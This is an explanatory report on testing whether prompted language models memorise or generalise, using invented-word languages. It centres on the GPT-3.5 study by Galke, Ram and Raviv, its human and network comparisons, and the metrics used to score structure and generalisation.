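# Testing whether a prompted language model memorises or generalises: artificial-language tasks and the effect of prompt and sampling choices

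## What an artificial-language test asks of a language model

An artificial-language test is an experiment on how a learner picks up words. A researcher invents a small vocabulary, shows the learner some of the words with their meanings, and then asks the learner to name an item. The learner can answer from memory if the item has already been shown, but has to work out how the words are formed if the item is a new combination of familiar features. Psychologists and linguists designed such tests for children and adults. Researchers now also give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

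With a language model, the whole lesson fits into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. A very short one could look like this:

```
shape: 3, angle: 45,  word: muif-a
shape: 3, angle: 135, word: muif-e
shape: 2, angle: 135, word: pok-e
shape: 4, angle: 225, word: fak-huif
shape: 1, angle: 315, word: fas-pok
shape: 2, angle: 135, word:
```

Each line describes a scene in which one of four shapes moves in a direction given in degrees. The shape and direction together are the meaning, and the made-up word beside them is the label. Volunteers invented these labels in a communication game, and Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) later used them to test OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*. The study's preprint, *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023), lists the labels.

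The last line gives a meaning, shape 2 at 135 degrees, but no label. The third line already gives the label for that meaning, *pok-e*, so this is a memorisation test, which the model can answer correctly by copying.

If the last line is instead "shape: 1, angle: 225, word:", the prompt tests generalisation, because none of its other lines has that combination. The examples still contain enough to work out an answer. *Muif-a* and *muif-e* share a shape and a first part, so the first part seems to represent the shape. *Muif-e* and *pok-e* share an angle and a last part, so the last part seems to represent the direction. Shape 1 is therefore *fas* and 225 degrees is *huif*, which gives *fas-huif*, the answer GPT-3.5 wrote when it had the full language in its prompt. Position matters because *pok* stands for shape 2 at the front of a word and for a direction at the back.

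Building the label from its parts in this way is rule use. A model could also copy the label of a similar scene, which would give *fas-pok* (same shape) or *fak-huif* (same direction). Both are wrong, though *fak-huif* differs from the right answer by only one letter.

### How the model arrives at a label

A language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, which is called next-token prediction. It learns to do this in training by predicting missing pieces in enormous amounts of writing, much of it from the web. The prompt above works without any instruction because, after five lines that end in a word, the most likely continuation of a sixth is another word of the same sort.

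A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. Common English words are often one token, while an invented word such as *fak-huif* is usually split into several. The model therefore has to produce the label in steps, and each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the many numbers that determine its predictions. The weights stay fixed during the test, so the example lines influence the answer only through the prompt, and the model retains nothing of the invented language if the researcher deletes them. Doing a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

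The researcher chooses how to turn the model's probabilities into a word. Suppose that after *fas-* a model gives *huif* a probability of 0.6, *pok* 0.3 and *e* 0.1 (treating each as one token, for simplicity). The program can draw at random in those proportions. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely options. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of *huif* rises to about 0.78, and at 2 it falls to about 0.47.

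As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of sampling the most probable next token approaches one. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, or decoding at temperature zero. In principle it yields the same label every time, which is convenient for an experiment, but the label alone does not show whether *huif* was much more probable than the alternatives or only slightly more.

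### Compositional and holistic languages

The language in the example is compositional because it builds its labels from reusable parts, each of which stands for an attribute value. Galke and colleagues illustrate this with the English phrase "white horse", which anyone who knows "white" and "horse" can understand. German also has the word *Schimmel* for a white horse, but knowing the German words for "white" and "horse" doesn't help someone understand it. A language made up entirely of such words would be holistic. Its labels would share no parts that carry meaning, so each one would have to be learned separately.

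The preprint of the GPT-3.5 study contains languages of both kinds, with labels for some of the same scenes:

| Meaning | Compositional language | Holistic language |
|---|---|---|
| shape 4, angle 120 | fak-e | wafk |
| shape 4, angle 225 | fak-huif | wufk |
| shape 4, angle 300 | fak-pok | suith |
| shape 3, angle 135 | muif-e | spuut |

Two of the words for shape 4, *wafk* and *wufk*, resemble each other, but *suith* doesn't fit the pattern. Small resemblances like this occur even in a language with almost no system, so researchers treat structure as a matter of degree. They measure it with a structure score, which rises as differences in form more closely follow differences in meaning.

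The distinction matters most for the generalisation test. A memorisation question works equally well in either language, since both *wufk* and *fak-huif* are in the examples to copy. But in the holistic language, the examples don't determine the word for a new meaning such as shape 3 at 225 degrees. A learner can reuse the word for a similar scene, splice two words together or make something up, and none of these is a mistake in the ordinary sense. The holistic language serves as a comparison, because answers to new meanings should be systematic only where the language has parts to recombine.

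### Where the method comes from

The use of made-up words to test whether someone has learned a rule or memorised examples goes back to Jean Berko's 1958 study, *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*. Berko showed children between four and seven a picture of a bird-like creature and told them it was a wug. She then showed them a picture of two and asked them to complete the sentence "There are two ____." A child could have memorised *witches* as the plural of *witch*, but not *gutches* as the plural of *gutch*, because Berko had made that word up.

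In Berko's test, 91% of the children gave *glasses* as the plural of *glass*, but only 36% gave *tasses* as the plural of *tass*, an invented word modelled on *glass*. Most of the others confidently said "two tass". A test with only real words would not have shown that most of the children knew a plural of this type but could not extend it to a new word. They did have a rule for simpler cases, since 91% said *wugs*.

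Berko's test used new words but kept English grammar, which the children had been learning for years. In an artificial-language experiment, the whole language is new. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, told adults that they were learning an "alien" language for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion. Participants trained on 14 of the pictures and then had to label all 27. The first labels were random syllables, so participants could learn them only by rote, which could not help with the 13 pictures left out of training. Each participant's answers then became the language for the next participant, in chains of ten people. The review *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* explains that this set-up combines the artificial-language experiments of psycholinguistics with the transmission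 chains of research on cultural evolution.

Towards the end of some chains, people reproduced the previous person's labels perfectly, including those for pictures they had never trained on. In the first experiment they did this without combining parts, because the languages had shrunk from 27 words to between two and five. In one of them, *tuge* covered everything that moved horizontally, so people could reuse it for any unseen picture of horizontal movement. Kirby and colleagues then ran the experiment again, removing duplicate labels from the training material before each new participant saw it, and compositional words appeared. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in one language, words for blue objects began with *l-* and words for bouncing ones ended in *-plo*. When a language model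 is tested this way, too, a right answer to a new meaning is evidence of combination only if the language gives different meanings different labels.

The two-part test used with language models comes from *What makes a language easy to learn?* (Raviv, de Heer Kloots and Meyer, 2021), in which 100 Dutch-speaking adults each learned one of ten languages that varied in structure, with ten people per language. Each language had labels for 23 scenes. Participants encountered each scene-label pair nine times over three blocks of watching, guessing and typing. They then labelled the same 23 scenes in a memory test and 13 new ones in a generalisation test. People who had learned more structured languages generalised more systematically. Exact recall was best for highly structured languages and worst for partly regular ones, which were recalled less well than languages with no structure. Raviv and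 colleagues tentatively suggest that learners of a partly regular language keep looking for rules that are not there.

*Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019) tested combination differently. Participants translated strings of pseudo-words into rows of coloured circles. If *dax* meant a red circle, *dax fep* meant three red circles, because *fep* was an instruction to repeat. Other words alternated colours or reversed the order of whole phrases, and participants had to apply them in combinations they had not studied. The examples stayed on the screen throughout, which is much closer to a prompt than anything in the earlier experiments.

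### Two senses of memorisation

There is more reason to use invented words with a language model than with a child. A model has trained on more text than anyone could check, and it may have copied a correct answer to an ordinary question from that text. Using *wug* no longer rules this out, because linguists have been writing about wugs for more than sixty years. If the researcher makes up new labels for the test, the answer has no earlier source.

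The researcher also controls the rule. Lake and colleagues wrote their own rules, chose functions that no single English word expresses easily, and shuffled the pairing of words and colours for each participant. Raviv and colleagues selected languages by structure score from a collection of 144 that earlier participants had created. Either way, the experimenter can say what the examples support, which is rarely possible with English.

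An artificial language is sure to be absent from a model's training data only if it has stayed off the web. Raviv and colleagues published their materials in 2021, so later web text used for training may include them. Using new labels, or reassigning the old labels to different meanings, would remove this doubt.

This concern involves a different kind of memorisation from the one in the test. In most writing about language models, a model has memorised a passage if it learned the passage in training and can reproduce it without seeing it in the prompt. In a memorisation test, the model has to reproduce a pair that is in the prompt and need not be stored in its weights. A model could be excellent at one and poor at the other. Here "memorisation" means reproducing a pair from the prompt, unless the text says otherwise.

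Even in that sense, "memorise" describes people better than models. Participants in the experiment of Raviv and colleagues studied the whole language in one session, then had to type each label with only the scene on the screen. Galke and colleagues report that people failed to reproduce the label exactly in 33.3% of cases. A model with all the pairs in its prompt only has to find the line with the right shape and angle and copy the label that follows, without retaining anything.

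Lake and colleagues gave people almost exactly this task as an attention check. Among the new instructions, they included a few that participants had already studied, with the answers visible. They excluded anyone who missed two or more of these from the analysis, which removed five of their thirty participants.

Similarly, a high memorisation score indicates that a model can use the prompt, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about the language. A low score is more informative. If a model cannot return *pok-e* when *pok-e* appears three lines earlier in the prompt, there is a more basic problem, perhaps with the format or the way the label splits into tokens, and the model's answers to new meanings are hard to interpret.

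The same difference affects comparisons on the generalisation test. People in the experiment of Raviv and colleagues had to remember the parts before they could combine them, whereas a model has the parts in its prompt. Lake and colleagues kept the examples on screen, which brings the comparison closer to equal terms. After the exclusions, their participants were right on 84.3% of new instructions with a single function word and on 76.0% of those that combined several. Even with the examples in view, people did not always apply a new rule correctly.

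## The GPT-3.5 study step by step

When Galke and colleagues gave the two-part test to GPT-3.5, it was unclear whether neural networks benefit from compositional languages. Several experiments in emergent communication, where networks develop their own signals while solving a task together, had found no link between how compositional the signals were and how well the networks handled new meanings.

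A large network has enough capacity to store every word separately, so it may never need to find the parts. But a part such as *muif* occurs in several words, so a network encounters it more often than any single word and might learn it better. To find out which effect is stronger, the study, published in *Nature Communications* in December 2024, compared three kinds of learner on the same ten languages: GPT-3.5, the 100 people from the experiment of Raviv and colleagues, and 1,000 small networks that started with random weights.

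### The ten languages

In the game that produced the ten languages, volunteers took turns to name a moving shape and to guess which scene a name meant. The supplement to the preprint, *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?*, lists the languages' structure scores:

| Languages | Structure scores | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| S1, B1 | 0.09, 0.07 | none |
| S2, B2 | 0.25, 0.35 | 35%, 9% |
| S3, B3 | 0.59, 0.58 | 13%, 17% |
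| S4, B4 | 0.79, 0.69 | none |
| S5, B5 | 0.84, 0.85 | none |

The scores run from 0.07 to 0.85, although the article's text gives 0.09 as the lowest. A language is more ambiguous the more it uses one label for several scenes. For example, one of the middle languages has a marker for diagonal movement that doesn't distinguish north-east from south-west. The four middle languages therefore differ from the rest in two ways, because their patterns are incomplete and some of their words are ambiguous.

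### How each learner took the test

The study used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in late 2022. Each question had its own prompt, which contained one unfinished line and all 23 pairs from the language being tested. Each language had 23 memorisation questions and 13 generalisation questions, for 36 prompts per language and 360 in total. Nothing carried over from one prompt to the next.

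The small networks were recurrent neural networks, which write a word one letter at a time and keep a running summary of what they have written. Galke and colleagues included them because GPT-3.5 and the adults were already proficient in at least one language, which might have explained any advantage. They trained 100 networks on each language for 100 rounds, starting each network from different random weights. Each round imitated the human lesson. The network first processed scenes with their labels, then chose which of a few scenes matched a label, and finally produced labels and received corrections.

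The three kinds of learner also received the scenes in different forms. People watched short videos, while GPT-3.5 got the shape and angle as text. The recurrent networks got six numbers, four to identify the shape and two (the sine and cosine of the angle) for the direction. Galke and colleagues wanted to give each learner the form it could process most easily, since people would struggle to find patterns in rows of six numbers. This is sensible, but it means that some learners had to infer more than others. For example, movement at 360 degrees is close to movement at 30 degrees. A person can see this in the video and the sine and cosine encode it, but GPT-3.5 had to infer it from the digits.

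### Memorisation: 17 wrong answers

People got 33.30% of the labels wrong, the recurrent networks 13.87% and GPT-3.5 7.39%. This order is not a ranking of ability, because GPT-3.5 could copy from its prompt and the recurrent networks' figure depends on when training stopped. According to the preprint's supplement, the average similarity between the networks' labels and the correct ones was 0.46 after 10 rounds, 0.83 after 40 and 0.97 after 100, where 1 is a perfect match.

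Structure helped the recurrent networks to memorise, mainly in the middle of training. When a language was one standard deviation more structured than average, the similarity between the networks' labels and the correct ones was higher by about 0.02 after 10 rounds, 0.09 after 40 and 0.005 after 100. By round 100 the networks had learned nearly everything, so structure could add little. GPT-3.5 was close to the maximum similarity from the start, because it only had to copy the labels.

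Galke and colleagues therefore also looked at the wrong answers. In all three groups, mistakes in the more structured languages were closer to the correct label. This finding rests on roughly 770 errors in 2,300 answers for people, roughly 3,200 in 23,000 for the recurrent networks, and 17 in 230 (7.39%) for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 averaged fewer than two errors per language, so two or three odd answers in one language could change the slope of the line.

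There is also a simpler explanation for the trend than better learning. When words share parts, almost any mistake that stays within the vocabulary will resemble the right answer. Suppose a model is asked about shape 4 at 225 degrees but copies the label for shape 4 at 300. In the compositional language B4, it writes *fak-pok* instead of *fak-huif*, and the first half of the word is still right. In the holistic language S1, the same mistake produces *suith* instead of *wufk*, which has only one letter in common with it. The error looks milder in B4 even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

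### Generalisation: more systematic answers in more structured languages

A new scene has no official label, so errors cannot be counted in the generalisation test. Galke and colleagues instead used a generalisation score, which is high when a learner gives similar labels to similar scenes across the known and new sets. People, GPT-3.5 and the recurrent networks all scored higher with more structured languages. In the recurrent networks, this advantage grew during training, unlike the advantage in memorisation.

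GPT-3.5's labels for new scenes also resembled people's labels more closely in the more structured languages. Galke and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared people with one another. They suggest that a structured language offers an obvious way to name a new scene, while an unstructured one leaves many equally good options, so any two learners are likely to choose differently. On this account, GPT-3.5 and people agree more when a language allows fewer reasonable answers, even if they arrive at those answers in different ways.

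The study prints some of the labels, which are more informative than the scores about what the learners did:

| Structure | New scene | A person | A recurrent network | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | shape 4, angle 45 | woti | kite | hihi |
| low | shape 3, angle 150 | ptiu | mimi | hihi |
| middle | shape 1, angle 30 | fewo-o-o-o | fewen | fewee |
| fairly high | shape 3, angle 360 | muif-i | muif-a | muif-i |
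| high | shape 4, angle 60 | smut-tkk | smut-tk | smut-ttk |
| high | shape 1, angle 315 | wef-ks | wef-kks | wef-kks |

In the least structured language, GPT-3.5 wrote *hihi* for two scenes that share neither shape nor direction. The recurrent network copied *kite*, which the language already uses for shape 4 at 60 degrees, only 15 degrees away. In the middle language, all three learners began the word for shape 1 with *few-*, but their endings differed.

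The study gives *muif-i* as an example of successful recombination. The recurrent network produced *muif-a*, which is the existing label for shape 3 at 45 degrees, so it may have copied a whole word from a neighbouring scene. Even so, *muif-a* differs from *muif-i* by only one letter, and Galke and colleagues note that it would count as very similar to the answer most people gave.

The language in the last two rows, S5, has a finer system. It marks 90 degrees with *-t* and 180 degrees with *-a*, and it labels a direction in between by combining the letters and doubling the one for the nearer direction, so *-aat* means 150 degrees. If *-k* stands for 360 degrees, as the learners' answers to another question suggest, the ending for 60 degrees should be *-ttk*. GPT-3.5 wrote *-ttk*, but the person and the recurrent network did not.

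Even a highly structured language does not always determine a single answer. For shape 1 at 315 degrees, two labels are defensible. S5 labels shape 3 at the same angle *pti-kks*, which supports *wef-kks*. However, 315 degrees is halfway between two main directions, and at 225 degrees, another halfway point, the language uses the short ending *-as*, which supports the person's *wef-ks*.

These examples show that GPT-3.5 at least sometimes does more than copy whole words. Its answer of *fas-huif* for shape 1 at 225 degrees is less clear evidence of this than it seemed from the short prompt at the start of this report. In the full language, the ending *-huif* covers a range of directions, including 210 degrees (*pok-huif* for shape 2) and 225 degrees (*fak-huif* for shape 4). If the 23 pairs include shape 1 at 210 or 240 degrees, its label there is probably *fas-huif*, and GPT-3.5 could have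 copied that word even though the combination of shape and angle was new.

### The choices behind the prompt

Galke and colleagues list the technical decisions they made for GPT-3.5, in most cases with a reason:

| Decision | What they did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Format | wrote the pairs in JSON, a standard notation for data | consistent input |
| Instruction | included no description of the task | to avoid bias and rely on next-token prediction alone |
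| Decoding | set the temperature to zero | to get the same answer every time |
| Characters | placed no limit on what the model could write | it can pick up the pattern from the examples |
| Earlier answers | left them out of later prompts | none |
| Tokenisation | kept the model's own | memorisation was high, and OpenAI's tokeniser split the words into single characters |

The article reports no results for GPT-3.5 under any alternative to these decisions. It does test alternative settings for the recurrent networks, and the link between structure and generalisation persisted across different network sizes and different weights for the guessing task in training. Its claim that the results are robust to such settings therefore applies only to the recurrent networks.

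The GPT-3.5 results therefore come from a single prompt wording. A sentence explaining that the words belong to an invented language might or might not have led the model to break them into parts more often. The methods section also omits the order in which the 23 pairs appeared. The tokenisation argument is incomplete too, because a high memorisation score shows only that GPT-3.5 could copy these strings of letters, which is easier than building new ones.

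Leaving earlier answers out of the prompt affects the comparison with people. A participant named all 13 new scenes in one sitting and could remember an ending they had invented for one scene when a similar scene came up. GPT-3.5 had no access to its earlier answers, so where the language gave it no rule, its inventions would be consistent only if the same examples led it to the same choice again.

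### What ten languages can support

With the temperature at zero, GPT-3.5 gave one set of answers per language, so its generalisation trend is a line fitted to ten points. Galke and colleagues show this line with a 95% interval but report formal significance tests only for the recurrent networks. As a rough guide, a correlation across ten points must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

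The points also fall into two separate groups, with four languages scoring 0.35 or less for structure and six scoring 0.58 or more. The line therefore largely compares a less structured group with a more structured one, and any other difference between the groups could contribute to it. The languages came out of a game, and nobody designed them to be alike in word length, spelling or the use of hyphens. The hyphen in *muif-i*, for example, shows where one part ends and the next begins, which could help a model regardless of how well the parts correspond to meanings.

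A researcher could check this by shuffling the labels of a structured language among its scenes. The words and hyphens would stay the same, and only how they relate to meaning would change.

For people, each point is an average over ten learners, and individual learners can differ a lot. The preprint lists eight remembered labels from each of several participants, chosen from across the range. One person who had learned S1 got all eight wrong, while another who had learned B1 got seven right, although neither language has much structure. A single run of GPT-3.5 doesn't show how much its answers would vary if, for example, the pairs were in a different order.

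The 1,000 recurrent networks don't make up for this, because they learned the same ten languages. The regression behind their results allows for differences between individual networks and between scenes, but has no term for differences between languages. It estimates that the generalisation score rises by 0.088 for each standard deviation of structure, with a standard error of 0.001. That error describes how precisely the trend is known for these ten languages, and the uncertainty about an eleventh language would be much larger.

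The agreement between the three kinds of learner has the same limit. People, GPT-3.5 and the recurrent networks all show the same trend, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one type of learner. A peculiarity of the languages could still have caused it, because that would affect all three.

Copying alone can also make the generalisation score rise as languages become more structured. Suppose a learner gives every new scene the label of the most similar known scene. In a structured language, that label has much in common with the labels of other similar scenes, so the learner's answers look systematic. The same strategy gets a low score in an unstructured language. The trend in GPT-3.5's scores is therefore good evidence that its answers reflect the structure of the examples, but weaker evidence that it used rules. The case for rule use depends more on individual answers such as *smut-ttk*.

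### Repeating the study

Galke and colleagues included a script for the GPT-3.5 experiment in their published code. A single command takes the name of a language, runs both tests through OpenAI's API and saves the answers. The command no longer reproduces the study, because OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, eleven months before the article appeared. OpenAI never released its weights, so other researchers cannot run the model on their own computers either.

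Nobody can now test whether text-davinci-003 would have answered differently if the prompt had included an instruction or the model's earlier answers. Researchers can give a newer model the same prompts, but if the results differ, they will not know whether the cause is the model or some detail of the set-up.

A record of the original answers is enough to reanalyse them. Galke and colleagues deposited the study's results in a public archive in November 2024, in six files totalling 196.8 megabytes. For GPT-3.5, the most useful record would be all 360 answers, each listed with the pairs in its prompt. A reader could then see which languages the 17 errors came from and count how many of the 130 labels for new scenes exactly copied a word in the prompt.

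## Scoring the answers

A memorisation question has a known answer, so the simplest score is exact match, which is 1 if the model's label is identical to the one in the prompt and 0 otherwise. The average over all questions is the share of labels the model got right. GPT-3.5's 17 errors in 230 were counted this way.

Raviv and colleagues chose exact match as their main measure before they collected any data, then found it too crude because a participant who typed five letters of a six-letter label correctly scored the same as one who typed something unrelated. They therefore added a score that gives credit for near misses. Under exact match, people's recall was lowest for partly regular languages with a structure score of 0.36, but under the new score it was lowest for languages with almost no structure, at 0.18. Many of the errors in partly regular languages must therefore have been small.

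### Measuring how far off a label is

The edit distance between two labels, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Turning *muif-a* into *muif-i* takes one edit. Turning *fas-i* into *muif-i* takes three substitutions and one insertion, for a distance of four. The hyphen counts as a character.

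One wrong letter matters more in a short word than in a long one, so researchers divide the edit distance by the length of the longer label. Subtracting the result from 1 gives production similarity:

```
normalised distance(a, b)   = edits(a, b) / length of the longer label
production similarity(a, b) = 1 - normalised distance(a, b)
```

If the right label is *muif-i*, the answer *muif-a* has a production similarity of 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, and *fas-i* has 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. Identical labels score 1, and labels with no characters in common score 0.

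### New meanings without an official answer

Neither score works for new meanings in the ten languages of the GPT-3.5 study, because the volunteers who made up those languages never named the 13 new scenes, and the examples often allow more than one label. Raviv and colleagues therefore scored whether a learner gives similar labels to similar scenes. This requires a distance between meanings, which Galke and colleagues call the semantic difference:

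```
semantic difference = (1 if the shapes differ, otherwise 0)
                      + difference in angle / 180
```

Raviv and colleagues give 180 degrees as the largest possible difference between two angles, so the angle term has to be measured the shorter way round the circle. Movements at 30 and 360 degrees are then 30 degrees apart, which gives 0.17 after division by 180. Galke and colleagues describe the term as the absolute difference in angles, but plain subtraction would give 330 degrees, or 1.83 after division, so anyone who recomputes the scores that way will get different numbers.

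The structure score and the generalisation score are both correlations between semantic differences and normalised distances. They use Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one falls as the other rises. With *x* for the semantic difference of a pair and *y* for its normalised distance:

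```
r = sum of (x - mean x)(y - mean y)
    / square root of [sum of (x - mean x)² × sum of (y - mean y)²]

structure score      = r over all pairs of labels in the language
generalisation score = r over all pairs of one known and one new scene
```

A language of 23 labels has 253 pairs for the structure score. With 13 new scenes, the generalisation score uses 13 × 23 = 299 pairs. For the known scenes, this score uses the labels that the learner produced in the memorisation test, which may differ from the official ones. A person who misremembers an ending but uses it consistently can therefore still score well. The choice of labels makes little difference for GPT-3.5, which reproduced nearly all the known labels correctly.

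A researcher who writes the language's rules does not need the correlation, because the rules determine the label for every new combination and the researcher can again score answers by exact match.

### A worked example

Take a language with two shapes, two directions and four labels: *fas-a* (shape 1, angle 0), *fas-i* (shape 1, angle 180), *muif-a* (shape 2, angle 0) and *muif-i* (shape 2, angle 180). It is perfectly regular. The six pairs are:

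| Pair | Semantic difference | Edits | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| fas-a, fas-i | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| fas-a, muif-a | 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| fas-a, muif-i | 2 | 5 | 0.83 |
| fas-i, muif-a | 2 | 5 | 0.83 |
| fas-i, muif-i | 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| muif-a, muif-i | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

The correlation between the second and last columns is 0.70, although the language has no exceptions. Shape and direction count equally in meaning, but changing the shape takes four edits and changing the direction takes only one. If the stems were single letters, as in *fa*, *fi*, *ma* and *mi*, the same system would score 1.00. Two languages can therefore get different structure scores just because their parts differ in length.

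Now suppose that *muif-i* is missing from the prompt and the model has to name shape 2 at 180 degrees. Its semantic difference is 2 from *fas-a* and 1 from each of the other two known scenes. The generalisation score depends on how far the answer is from the three known labels:

| Answer | Distance from fas-a | Distance from fas-i | Distance from muif-a | Generalisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
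| muif-i (built from parts) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| muif-a (copied, same shape) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| fas-i (copied, same direction) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| muf-i (misspelt) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

A perfect answer scores 0.69, so the score is not a percentage correct. Copying *muif-a*, which has the wrong ending, scores 0.33, about half as much. Copying *fas-i* is the same kind of mistake, since that scene is just as close in meaning, but it scores below zero because the incorrect stem is longer than the correct ending.

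In the last row, *muf-i*, which is *muif-i* with a letter missing, scores higher than the correct label. The missing letter happens to make the answer's distances from *fas-i* and *muif-a* more equal, which matches their equal semantic differences. With only three pairs, one letter can change the score a lot. Over 299 pairs such accidents will mostly cancel out, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the right answer gets the highest score.

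### Comparing scores between languages and studies

Raviv and colleagues noticed that the raw correlation puts unstructured languages at a disadvantage. A learner's labels for known scenes have little system in such a language, so even a sensible new label cannot fit them well. They corrected for this by rescaling each person's score:

```
rescaled score = (r - lowest r in the whole experiment)
                 / (highest r for that language - lowest r in the whole experiment)
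```

The lowest correlation in the experiment was −0.069. The highest was 0.5 for one language with little structure and 0.88 for a highly structured one. A raw correlation of 0.5 is therefore rescaled to 1.00 for the less structured language and 0.60 for the more structured one. Raviv and colleagues call the generalisation score a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it.

Galke and colleagues describe the score without the original rescaling. If their figures are raw correlations, some of the rise in scores for more structured languages comes from the measure itself. The rescaling would not have worked for GPT-3.5 anyway, because there was only one set of answers per language. That set's score would also be the language's highest, so every language would score exactly 1.

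The structure score also depends on the choice of correlation coefficient. Research on communicating networks usually calls this score topographic similarity, and the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) defines it with Spearman's coefficient, which correlates ranks instead of values. On the four-label language, Spearman's coefficient gives 0.85 and Pearson's gives 0.70. Structure scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same coefficient and the same distances.

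### What the correlations miss

A language can be built from parts and still get a low structure score. Suppose shape 1 has two names, *fas* and *gom*, and its label at 180 degrees is *gom-i* instead of *fas-i*. The structure score of the four-label language falls from 0.70 to 0.52, because two scenes with the same shape no longer share a stem. Free word order has a similar effect. *Fas-i* and *i-fas* contain the same parts, but turning one into the other takes four edits out of a possible five.

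Conklin and Smith raised this objection in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* (2023). They trained pairs of networks in which one described a meaning in up to six letters and the other reconstructed the meaning from those letters. The smallest networks communicated about 97.5% of unseen meanings correctly, yet their languages had an average structure score of only 0.21. A perfectly regular language built for comparison scored 0.62, and a random one scored 0.00. Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), reprints the results.

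They conclude that the score measures regularity, meaning how far a language sticks to one form for each part of a meaning, and that a language can be compositional without being very regular. English, for example, has synonyms and some freedom of word order. They assume that a language must be compositional if networks can use it for unseen meanings. We can't assume this in a prompt test, because how the model handles unseen meanings is the open question. Even without that assumption, a low structure score does not show that a language lacks parts.

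The opposite error occurs when one label covers many meanings. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had two copies of the language model Llama 3 70B play a naming game with 27 meanings, which combined three shapes, three colours and three amounts. They print the full vocabulary from the run that ended with the most structure. It has only 15 different labels, so some cover several meanings. *Ginupepi*, for example, means two of shape 2 in blue, orange or green. The vocabulary still looks orderly, with *pepi* for two objects and *pitite* for three, and its generalisation score is 0.79.

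Of the 12 labels for new meanings in that vocabulary, six are exact copies of labels for known ones. But the language barely marks colour, so its rules would also give a new scene the same label as a known scene that differs only in colour. The generalisation score cannot distinguish copying from applying the rules, and it stays high because labels that ignore one attribute can still reflect the other two.

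### Entropy measures

Conklin and Smith proposed four measures that treat each kind of variation separately. All four use entropy, which is low when one outcome is nearly certain and high when many are equally likely. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the probabilities *p* of all outcomes, so it is 0 when one outcome is certain and log *n* when *n* outcomes are equally likely.

The calculation starts with a table of how often each character occurs at each position in the labels for a given attribute value, such as shape 1. From this table come four scores, each between 0 for no variation and 1 for the maximum:

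- Synonymy is the entropy of the characters used for a value, at the position where that entropy is lowest, divided by the logarithm of the number of available characters. If a value is equally often *A* or *B* at its most consistent position and there are four characters, its synonymy is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5.
- Homonymy reverses the question. It is the entropy of the values that a given character can stand for, again at the most consistent position and divided by its maximum.
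- Word-order freedom averages the character entropies over all values of an attribute, position by position, and takes the lowest average. A low figure means that the attribute has a regular place in the label.
- Entanglement compares those averages for two attributes. It is high when both attributes affect the same positions, as in English *went*, which expresses the action and the past tense together.

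*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three alongside the structure score for languages that people and Llama 3 developed together. These three are less suited to the languages of the GPT-3.5 study, partly because they count positions from the start of the label. The ending *-a* is the fifth character of *fas-a* but the sixth of *muif-a*, so a regular ending can look irregular when stems differ in length. If the labels have hyphens, splitting them there and comparing whole parts would avoid this.

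The other problem is sample size. Conklin and Smith had 15,625 meanings, with each value occurring 625 times. In a language of 23 scenes, an angle may occur only once. It then has only one label, so its entropy is zero and it appears to have no synonyms, whether or not the language has them. Even with more data, the measures do not always show clear differences. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) applied all four measures to communicating networks and found no clear trend across two datasets, apart from a small drop in entanglement under one training method.

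### Repeated labels and reused parts

Two simpler counts suit small languages better. The share of unique labels is the number of different labels divided by the number of meanings. For the vocabulary with *ginupepi*, it is 15/27, or 56%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found an average of 62.1% over all 15 runs of their game. When they passed languages on through eight generations of models, the share fell from 70.7% to 51.9%. The structure score did not reveal this loss, since it rose slightly, though not significantly.

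N-gram diversity measures how much labels reuse strings of characters. An n-gram is a run of *n* neighbouring characters, and diversity is the number of different n-grams in all the labels divided by the total number. Counting hyphens as characters, the four labels *fas-a*, *fas-i*, *muif-a* and *muif-i* contain 18 two-character runs, of which nine are different, so their diversity for *n* = 2 is 0.5. Kouwenhoven and colleagues average the result over lengths from one to five.

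Low diversity can mean that a language recombines parts or that it repeats whole words. If all four meanings had the label *fas-a*, diversity would fall further, to 0.25. Diversity is therefore useful only alongside the share of unique labels.

### Baselines for chance and for copying

A structure score also needs a comparison with chance. The usual significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations, but pairs of labels are not independent. Each of the 23 labels appears in 22 pairs, so one odd label affects all 22.

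Carr, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World*, used the Mantel test to compare the correlation for a real language with the correlations for the same labels randomly reassigned to meanings. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the real correlation exceeds the average for the shuffled labels.

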